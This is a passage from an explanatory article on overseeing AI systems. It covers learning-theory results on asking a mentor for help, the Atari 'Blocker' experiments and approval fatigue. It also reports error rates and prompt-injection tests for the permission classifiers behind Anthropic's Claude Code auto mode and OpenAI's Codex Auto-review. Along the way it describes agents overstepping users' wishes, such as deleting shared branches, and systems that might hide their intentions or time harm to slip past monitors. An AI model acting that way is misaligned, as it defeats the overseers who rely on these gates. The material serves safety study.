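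All these estimates require a way to recognise failures. To estimate how often the shop's overseer model approves a fraud, for example, the shop needs someone who can identify the frauds. The Alignment Research Center doesn't yet know how to build a detector with a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe without flagging useful behaviour.

Distribution shift also remains a problem, because a developer can only estimate how often a model fails on cases that testers know how to produce. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a system that intends to cause harm and knows of one future situation that would give it a good opportunity. If testers can't construct that situation, a low risk estimate for all other cases could be accurate and still leave out this danger.

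### Training on actions before taking them

Buhl and colleagues suggest making the correction before the harm occurs. In a high-stakes setting, their system could propose several candidate actions, and the developers could run the debates and the training on those before the system carried out any of them.

At the shop, the system might propose to pay the new account, pay the old one, or hold the payment. If the overseer model marks paying the new account as a mistake, the system can learn from it while the $2 million is still in the bank. The shop can wait because a supplier will usually tolerate a day's delay. A system that has to shut a valve within a second may not have time for this.

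Buhl and colleagues hope training on candidates will keep the system's error rate low even when the cases change. They also hope to reduce the remaining losses by generating many candidates. Suppose 1% of candidates are dangerous and a check catches nine out of ten of them. If the shop carries out only candidates that pass, about 0.1% of its actions will still be dangerous, or about ten in 10,000. Buhl and colleagues therefore say the idea gets only "some of the way" to making a high-stakes deployment safe.

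The benefit also depends on how the system chooses among the candidates. Picking the highest-scoring one is the best-of-n selection that Gao and colleagues studied. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a fraudulent payment request that looks perfect.

Candidate training corrects the system earlier, but the correction still comes from the overseer model. If the overseer would approve the forged email after the payment, it will also approve it beforehand, and training will make the system more confident in the same mistake. Nothing in the email shows who owns the new account, so however long the shop debated it, someone would still have to call the supplier to find out.

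## What can be proved about asking for help

If the shop's model asked the accountant before every payment, it would be as safe as she is, but it would save her no work. To reduce her work, it has to learn from her answers and ask less and less often. Theorists call someone in her position a *mentor*, a competent person whom a learner can ask for the right action. A mentor answers before the learner acts, and the learner does what she says, whereas the overseer in Christiano's counterfactual loop may answer long afterward.

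### A learner with one attempt

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that must avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. At each step t, the learner sees an input x[t], such as a payment request, and either chooses an action y[t] or asks a mentor. The payoff μ[t](x[t], y[t]) is the chance of getting through that step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs. For example, three payments with payoffs of 1, 0.99 and 0.98 give a chance of about 97%.

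The learner's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the whole run minus its own. If the accountant would get through the year without one 99.9% of the time and the model 97% of the time, the regret is 0.029. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The √T bounds for low-stakes errors let the total loss grow as long as the average falls. With catastrophes, the total risk has to shrink, so a learner that expects a longer run must be more careful at every step.

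The learner's only information is what the mentor would have done in the cases where the learner asked. It never sees the payoffs. If the shop pays a new account and nothing goes wrong, nobody finds out whether the risk was zero or 5%.

To use those answers elsewhere, it needs some link between cases. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*. If π(x) is the action the mentor would take on input x, then for any two inputs x and x′,

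|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The left side is the extra risk of handling x with the answer the mentor gave for x′. The constant L limits how fast this risk can grow with the distance between x and x′. If the accountant approved a $1,000 payment to a supplier, approving $1,010 to the same supplier can be only slightly riskier than doing what she would do with that payment.

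### Why occasional questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalization, a learner's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of inputs on which it asks for help falls to zero. In that case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe, while the mentor never does. The result holds even if the inputs are random points between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

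The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which of two actions is safe there. Neither action carries any risk at the edges of a section, but the wrong one is most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability 1/(2f) if L is 1. Asking for help in one section gives no information about any other.

Suppose the learner makes a million decisions across 20,000 sections and asks for help 10,000 times. It never asks in at least half of the sections, so it has to guess there, and about half of its guesses are wrong. That makes about 250,000 wrong decisions, each with an average chance of one in 80,000 of causing a catastrophe. The learner's chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about e⁻³·¹, or 4%.

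Its chance would be 73% with 100,000 questions and ten times as many sections, but practically zero with 1,000 questions and a tenth as many sections. In this construction the chance depends only on the share of decisions on which the learner asks, so a learner that asks 10% of the time keeps its 73% chance however long it runs. If the share keeps falling, the chance falls too.

No single guess in this example is very dangerous, because local generalization limits how bad it can be, but the learner makes so many guesses that a catastrophe becomes likely.

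The construction also has no action that is safe in every situation. A shop that can hold any payment indefinitely could avoid all fraud by never paying anyone. This would count as success in the model, which considers only catastrophes, but the shop would soon lose its suppliers.

### When the mentor's rule is simple

The construction needs a mentor whose rule has a separate coin toss for every section, so the rule becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. Plaut and colleagues show that the learner can succeed if the mentor's rule belongs to a known class of sufficiently simple rules. They measure simplicity with the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension, two standard quantities from learning theory that describe how freely the rules in a class can assign answers to cases.

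A rule with a single cut-off, such as refusing returns after 30 days, is simple by the first measure but not by the second, because a customer could always ask about the midpoint of the range where the cut-off might still lie. When only the VC dimension is finite, Plaut and colleagues therefore also require that inputs are not too concentrated, so that nobody can aim every case at the cut-off.

Their algorithm keeps a list of candidate rules for the mentor's behaviour and gives each a weight. At each step:

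1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor. It then lowers the weight of every candidate rule that would have given a different answer.
2. Otherwise, it draws a rule at random, with heavier rules more likely, and sees which action the rule recommends.
3. It looks for the nearest recorded case in which the mentor chose that same action. If the nearest one is too far away, it asks the mentor and records her answer.
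4. If there is one close enough, it takes the action.

For instance, if the algorithm draws a rule that recommends paying a supplier, it needs a similar case in which the accountant paid. A similar case in which she held the payment doesn't count.

The random questions limit how often the algorithm makes the mistake of picking a different action from the mentor, and the distance check limits the danger of each mistake. If the learner makes at most M mistakes and never acts on an answer from farther away than r, its regret is at most M × L × r. For example, 1,000 mistakes with L equal to 1 and r equal to 0.00001 add at most 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. A smaller r makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more questions.

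If n numbers describe each case, the algorithm's regret after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), slightly slower than T. With one number per case, the regret falls as T^(−1/3) and the share of steps with a question falls as T^(−1/6).

Neither local generalization nor a simple mentor's rule is enough alone. The coin-toss construction satisfies local generalization, but any learner that seldom asks fails there because the mentor's rule is too complicated. Such a learner also fails if the rule is simple but a single departure from it is always fatal, and Plaut and colleagues prove this even for inputs that are not too concentrated.

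### An example with one number

Suppose a hospital's system chooses between a full and a half dose of a drug, based on a kidney score between 0 and 1. The pharmacist gives a half dose below 0.37 and a full dose above it. Too much can poison a patient with weak kidneys, and too little can leave a dangerous disease untreated. For simplicity, assume the wrong dose kills with a probability equal to the distance between the patient's score and 0.37. A full dose at 0.36 therefore carries a 1% risk of death.

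When each case is described by one number, Plaut and colleagues give a simpler algorithm that works for any sequence of cases. It divides the range into g equal buckets. The system asks the pharmacist about the first case in each bucket and copies her answer for later cases there. Once a bucket has handled T/g cases, the system splits it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet.

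With a million patients and 20,000 buckets, each bucket is 0.00005 wide and handles 50 patients before it splits. The pharmacist's answer can change only inside the bucket that contains 0.37, so the system copies her correctly everywhere else. In that one bucket, a wrong dose has at most a one in 20,000 chance of killing the patient, so 50 wrong doses add at most 0.25% to the total risk. After the split, the half that contains 0.37 is half as wide and adds at most 0.125%. Each further split halves this limit again, so the total can't exceed 0.5%.

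The system asks at most 20,000 questions for the original buckets. At most 20,000 splits can occur, each creating two new buckets, so it asks at most 60,000 questions in all, or 6% of the decisions. With 100 million patients and 200,000 buckets, the total risk is still at most 0.5%, and the system asks questions about at most 0.6% of the patients.

The splitting guards against an unlucky run of cases. Without it, a million patients with scores just below 0.37 could all get a full dose because the first patient in their bucket scored just above 0.37. Each would have up to a one in 20,000 chance of dying, so as many as 50 deaths could be expected.

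If the right dose also depended on weight and age, there would be 20,000³, or eight trillion, buckets of the same width. The pharmacist could never answer a question for each one.

### When an action changes what comes next

A shop has to pay its suppliers as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a learner that must also earn a reward, when its actions affect which situations it meets later and some changes are permanent.

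A choice between two untried actions shows why a learner may need help. One action leads to a high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to a low reward forever ("Hell"). Without help, the learner can't tell which is which, and after a wrong choice it can never try the other.

Some earlier definitions of regret miss this failure because they compare the learner with a better policy only in the situations the learner reaches. Once the learner is in Hell, every action is equally bad, so its regret stops growing. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a learner that chooses Hell while the mentor chooses Heaven has a regret of T − 1.

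The result comes from reusing the algorithm that avoids catastrophe. Because the learner never sees payoffs, its guarantee holds for every smooth enough definition of the danger at once. Under one such definition, the danger is entering situations the mentor would have avoided. A learner that rarely does this ends up in much the same situations as the mentor and so earns much the same reward. The theorem multiplies the regret from the catastrophe problem by about T, so that regret has to approach zero for the result to be useful. When each case is described by one number, the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/4), so the total loss is of order T^(3/4) and the average loss per step goes to zero.

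The number of questions also grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is better than in the earlier paper. But when n is large, the share of steps on which the learner asks falls extremely slowly, as this table shows (it ignores constants):

| Numbers describing each case (n) | How many times longer the learner must run to halve the share of questions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 256 |
| 10 | 4 million |
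| 20 | 4 trillion |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The learner starts with no knowledge and learns only by asking, so its questions have to cover the whole range of cases. They expect that an initial set of recorded decisions could cut the number of questions considerably. A shop with ten years of payment records would already have such a set.

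### Asking when predictions disagree

A learner can also decide when to ask without measuring distance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that holds many models of the person it imitates. Each model gives probabilities for what she would do next and has a weight that depends on how well it has predicted her so far. The imitator considers a model if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all models with higher weights. A smaller α includes more models and makes the imitator more cautious.

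The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives a 95% probability that the accountant will pay and a 5% probability that the accountant will hold the payment, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator pays with probability 60%, holds with probability 5% and asks with probability 35%. If both models gave 60% and 40%, it would never ask, because the uncertainty would be in the accountant's behaviour and more questions wouldn't reduce it.

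Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model of the person always stays among the models the imitator takes seriously with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this lower bound is 99.9%. They also prove that the sum of the cubes of the imitator's asking probabilities has a finite expected value, so its questions become rarer over time, though they may never stop.

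As long as the true model is among those the imitator is considering, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action without asking than the person would be to choose it. If the imitator asks with probability q, the overall chance of any action is therefore at most (1 + q) times what it would be if the person decided. These factors multiply over successive steps. If the imitator asks with probability 10% on each of ten steps and never again, an event with a one-in-a-million chance under the person has at most a 2.6-in-a-million chance under the imitator.

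This limit applies to any event, including omissions and events that nobody has listed as catastrophes. The head of customer service would almost certainly ask about the suspicious addresses at some point in 1,000 refunds, so her never asking is an unlikely event.

The general theorem is much weaker than this example because it has to allow for the largest number of questions that the limit on cubes permits. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true model starts with a weight of a tenth, and α is one in a thousand. After 1,000 decisions, the theorem gives a limit below 100% only for events that the person would cause less than about once in 10³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ tries. It is useful in practice only for things the person would essentially never do. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether better limits are possible.

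In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than that. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it started with about half a million models of her. A client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching his tastes. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 recommendations each, the imitator asked her an average of 487 times per run, and no client left.

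In the simulation, the imitator's list included the true model, as the theorems require. Cohen and colleagues expect that no model will match a real accountant exactly. The developers also have to choose α without knowing the true model's starting weight.

Disagreement can be useful even when some predictors are malicious. Christiano proposed finding a good predictor by searching for questions on which the predictors disagree and asking a person those questions. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* points out that a malicious predictor could deliberately disagree about a strange question that does harm if put to a person. The post suggests considering only questions that come up naturally. If the predictors with good records disagree about one, the system asks the person and scores each predictor against the person's answer. Otherwise, it gives the answer they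 agree on.

In the simplest case, each predictor gives one definite answer and one predictor is always right. Asking about a disagreement then exposes at least one bad predictor, so a group of ten needs at most nine questions. When the remaining predictors all agree, their answer is right because the good one is among them. The post expresses hope for a similar limit when predictors give probabilities, but doesn't prove one.

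A bad predictor can still control when it disagrees. It might agree with the others for a year and then object when stopping to ask does the most harm. As a partial remedy, the system can look ahead for questions likely to come up and settle disputed ones early. For example, the shop could check next month's payments on a quiet Monday. According to the post, this search must not be too powerful, because it might again find the strange questions that malicious predictors would try to put in front of a person.

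### Early tests

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognise states they couldn't get out of alone, such as having pushed an object off a table. The robots learned to avoid these states and to call for help if they entered one. The method needed fewer human interventions than earlier ones. Calling for help afterwards works when a person can put the object back on the table, but it is too late once a payment has gone to a thief.

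A later experiment tested whether asking helps an agent whose surroundings have changed since training. It used CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while dodging enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of each level. In hand-picked videos on the website *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent trained on such levels runs to the end even when the coin is somewhere else, so its goal matched the intended one only in training.

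In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let agents in this game ask for help and compared several rules for when to ask. They report that asking consistently improved the agents' performance. In its 2024 summary, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley answers "mostly yes" to whether asking can mitigate the problem, but adds that the methods have "substantial weaknesses".

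The result supports the general idea, but missing a coin does very little harm. The game also shows why an agent can have trouble recognising an unfamiliar case. An agent that learned to run to the right never needed to pay attention to the coin, so it may not notice anything unusual about a level with the coin in a new place.

### Can the learner measure similarity?

In the theory, the distance between two cases has to reflect how differently a person should treat them. Two account numbers that differ by one digit look almost the same, but one may belong to the supplier and the other to a thief. If the shop's model measured similarity by the text of an email, the forged request would be very close to hundreds of honest ones, and the model would pay without asking.

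Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar problem with X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance measure based only on size would be misleading, and a better one would place the two spots far apart. The learner only needs to find the distance to the nearest recorded case, without knowing how the measure works or how large L is.

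This makes the theory more general, but much of the difficulty now lies in choosing the measure of distance. The measure can place the thief's account far from the supplier's only if it reflects who owns each one, which is what the accountant would phone to find out. The shop can use a cruder measure and treat any account it has never paid before as unfamiliar. That catches the forged email and leads to a few unnecessary calls, but someone has to know in advance that the account matters.

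Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner computes distances perfectly, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar cases is a major unsolved problem. Asking when models disagree avoids the need for distances, but it fails in a similar way if every model on the list makes the same mistake. For example, if every model leaves out the account number, they will all give the same answer, to pay the thief, and the learner won't ask.

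### Is the mentor good enough?

Both theories compare the learner with the person it asks. If the forged email would fool the accountant too, a model that pays the thief has zero regret. Even a mentor who is very safe on each decision may cause a catastrophe over many decisions, and a learner with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use AI in those applications.

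The proofs also assume that the mentor never gets tired. In the dosing example, the pharmacist may have to answer 60,000 questions, which would take 1,000 hours at a minute each. The calculation assumes that her rule stays the same throughout and that she needs to know only the current case. Cohen and colleagues allow the mentor's answer to depend on everything that has happened so far, but the mentor then has to know that history when the system asks. Experiments are needed to find out how well real people answer.

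### Is there time to wait?

In both theories, the person answers at once and nothing else changes until she does. Supplier payments come close to meeting these conditions, but in an emergency a system may have neither time to ask nor a harmless action to take while it waits. In the dosing example, withholding the drug while the system looks for the pharmacist could be as dangerous as giving the wrong dose.

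Where holding an action is safe, the system can hold every unfamiliar case until someone answers. The delay costs money but doesn't cause a catastrophe. Where holding is unsafe, the developers have to arrange for answers before the system needs them, for instance by having the pharmacist decide what to do for unusual patients. That works only for cases that someone can foresee. Plaut and colleagues also suggest studying learners that have no mentor and become more careful after a near miss, as a person might after serious food poisoning, but their current model doesn't cover this.

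## What happened when models took over approvals from people

The proofs about asking for help assume a person who never tires and a learner that recognises unfamiliar cases. Developers who replace a human approver with a model usually have neither.

### Blocking bad moves in Atari games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without making a single catastrophic mistake. Atari games have no real catastrophes, so they chose one outcome in each of three games to treat as catastrophic. The agent had to avoid moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. In Road Runner, it had to avoid losing a life on the first level, which mostly meant keeping away from the Coyote.

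Their method has three steps:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watches every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent is about to make a catastrophic move, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The researchers train a neural network, the "Blocker", to predict which moves the person would block. They set its cut-off so that it blocks too much rather than too little.
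3. The person leaves, and the Blocker guards the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Without any oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker in place, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents that were not in its training data, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

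In Road Runner, the Blocker cut the death rate from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000. An earlier version did much worse. The game lets an agent score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way to do this that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Christiano describes this kind of repair in his low-stakes argument, but it would have come too late if the deaths had been real.

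Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophic moves but not blocked from making them. These agents made far fewer such moves than unsupervised ones, but they never stopped making them. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, since an agent that rarely enters the forbidden zone gets little training experience of the penalty. Even the agent trained with the Blocker kept attempting the forbidden move about once in 100 episodes. The attempts became four times rarer when the researchers switched off its learning, and ceased when they also removed the randomness from its choices. So continued training can correct low-stakes errors but also bring back a high-stakes one, and the Blocker has to stay in place even after the agent has learned to avoid the forbidden move.

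### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend watching:

C = t × r × N,

where t is the time to judge one observation, r is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to learn from. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, r was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about four and a half hours.

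The ratio r was low because an untrained agent keeps trying catastrophic moves, and it rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. If the agent had been this careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching, or about 330 eight-hour shifts, and they would have taught only one very simple rule. In a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Watching all those frames would take a person at least a year.

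Training a good overseer model therefore takes more human time when the agent is better behaved. Saunders and colleagues suggest deliberately looking for catastrophes, which lowers r, and letting the person rest while the agent is in familiar situations. But whatever decides when to call the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which again requires recognising unfamiliar cases.

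The experiments were also easy for the person. They included only catastrophes that a player can avert at the last moment, so the person didn't need to be good at the game, and the game could be slowed down.

The Blocker was trained only on labelled examples, with no prior information about the games. A large language model can already predict fairly well what deleting a database does, so a developer can describe in words what it should block. The gates on coding agents work this way, which removes much of the labelling work.

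### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The article attributes this to *approval fatigue*, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to each request.

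People approved requests inattentively before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that few people attend to or understand permission screens when installing software, and that people accept consent dialogs out of habit if they look like familiar boilerplate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that repeated warnings also get less attention over time.

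Asking more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two approval gates on the same coding agent. One sends its reviewer five requests, and the reviewer reads each carefully. The other sends hundreds, and by the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer is ready to approve anything, even a malicious action. If attention declines this way, asking about only some actions is safer than asking about all of them.

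Many users turn approval requests off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

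A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. Claude Code users were approving 97% of requests by August, and Anthropic accepts that most of those requests were probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic contrasts the 3% of requests that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude Code proposes an approach before starting work.

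The contrast suggests that people object when they have something substantial to consider. But a programmer may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design, and few people have such preferences about routine commands. The gap therefore doesn't show how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

### How auto mode decides

*Auto mode* is Anthropic's substitute for these requests. It began in March 2026 as a research preview, and Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans. Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

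The system as Anthropic described it in March sorts actions into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers can review them later with version control, software that keeps past versions of the code.
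3. A classifier checks everything else before it runs, including commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Anthropic treats ρ, the largest loss one decision can cause, as small for actions in the first two tiers and doesn't spend computing time on them.

In the third tier, the classifier is a language model that works in two stages. The first stage outputs only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely necessary.

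When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decisions go back to the person, or the program stops if the agent is running unattended.

The classifier works from written rules and the user's own messages. More than 20 default rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending internal files outside the company, switching off logging and skipping review on shared systems. Users can edit these rules and a short list of exceptions to them. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the particular action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code) and the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

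The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval. Anthropic also tested a version without the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Anthropic calls the classifier a substitute for a human approver, so it is an overseer model acting as a gate. Unlike the Atari Blocker, it follows instructions, and Anthropic doesn't describe training it on any one overseer's answers. Christiano's counterfactual loop consults a person on a random sample of decisions, whereas this system returns to the user after repeated blocks, so ordinary use doesn't measure how often the classifier approves something the user would have refused.

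### Error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
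| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. If a company's agents sent the classifier a million actions a day, 100 of them dangerous, the first stage alone would let about 7 of the 100 through and block 85,000 harmless actions. Both stages together would let 17 through and block 4,000 harmless ones. Programmers would probably switch off a classifier that interrupted them 85,000 times a day, so using both stages may still be safer, even though they miss more dangerous actions.

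The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be between roughly 9% and 30%. The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. They therefore exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed, which might be harder for the classifier to catch.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the agent overwrites the shared record of changes to do it. The classifier notices the overwriting but wrongly treats the request as permission. The user would have refused if the agent had asked, so the classifier mispredicted the overseer's answer. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every fix did more harm than good.

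Anthropic acknowledges that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. The classifier is a large improvement for a user who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for one who reads every request carefully.

### A test with 1,053 people

To test how carefully people read permission requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work with Claude Code. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

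People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The figures in Anthropic's report also show how often each caught what the other missed:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier mistakenly allowed 116 commands, and people stopped only 6 of those. If the classifier and people had made mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder than average for people to catch. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

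Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of why testers approved so many dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even early in a session.

The study has several limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so they had much less to lose than programmers whose files are at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, and a classifier with written rules against dangerous commands should do well on them. The study is much weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles requests like "Clean up the PR", where a command can be fine or terrible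 depending on what the user meant.

The test also measured people who were approving a long stream of requests in the middle of other work. It gives no reason to think that an accountant who gets one question a month, and has time to call the supplier, would miss 86% of frauds.

Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each on a scale from 0 to 10. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among auto mode sessions, the figure was 2.4%. Users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions and depend on the grading model's judgement.

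### Tests by outside groups

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, was one of two outside companies that tested auto mode for Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic hadn't seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Learning from one set of failures therefore helped the classifier with different ones, while the injury classifier's training largely failed to help in this way.

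The other company, Trajectory Labs, tested *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to take control of an agent that reads it. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with the permission checks off, so the test gives little information about the gate. The attacks had also been prepared against an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted to the newer ones might do better.

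Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, would love to believe that Anthropic has solved this problem but wants more independent confirmation.

The first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), came out less than two weeks after the launch article. The researchers wrote 128 requests in which the user's goal is clear but the scope or the risk is not. In response, the agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared auto mode's decisions with the right answers.

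Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project, which the second tier allows. Among the 160 actions it checked, the classifier still missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed.

Ji and colleagues say that this doesn't contradict the 17%, because they tested a very different mix of cases. They made their requests ambiguous on purpose, while ordinary work includes many clear ones. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed, for example by giving it more information about whether a destination is public. But their result is consistent with Anthropic's own account of the misses, because in both tests the classifier struggled to judge how far the user's permission extended.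 An ambiguous request often doesn't contain the answer, so even a perfect reader would have to ask. The high miss rate on edits inside the project also shows that an edit can be high-stakes even if the programmer can review it later.

### OpenAI's Codex Auto-review

In April 2026, OpenAI released a similar gate, Auto-review, for its coding agent, Codex. Codex normally works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area with fixed limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Auto-review sends requests to act outside the sandbox to a second agent instead of the user. The second agent weighs the user's intentions, the security policy and the likely effects. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Auto-review*, everything else stays the same, including the sandbox's limits.

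Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the drop in interruptions with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. If the user had still been approving these actions, they would have been interrupted 720 times instead of three. OpenAI estimates that interruptions fell overall by a factor of roughly 200.

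OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. This figure measures convenience and doesn't show whether any of the approved requests were harmful. Dangerous cases are too rare in OpenAI's traffic to test on, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial ones. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of the cases in which an agent overstepped the user's wishes and missed 9.7%. This miss rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17% on real cases or 5.7% on artificial leaks, because the companies built their tests separately.

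The reviewer stopped 99.3% of prompt injection attacks in three categories. When the researchers included destructive deletions and tampering with data, the figure dropped to 90.2%, although they thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. A result like this depends a good deal on what the tester counts as harmful.

OpenAI also warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Its own testers found cases in which the reviewer wrongly approved commands. The company also doesn't claim that Auto-review protects against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make its request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. The sandbox's limits don't depend on a model's judgement, so they hold even when the reviewer makes a mistake, unless the reviewer has approved an exception.

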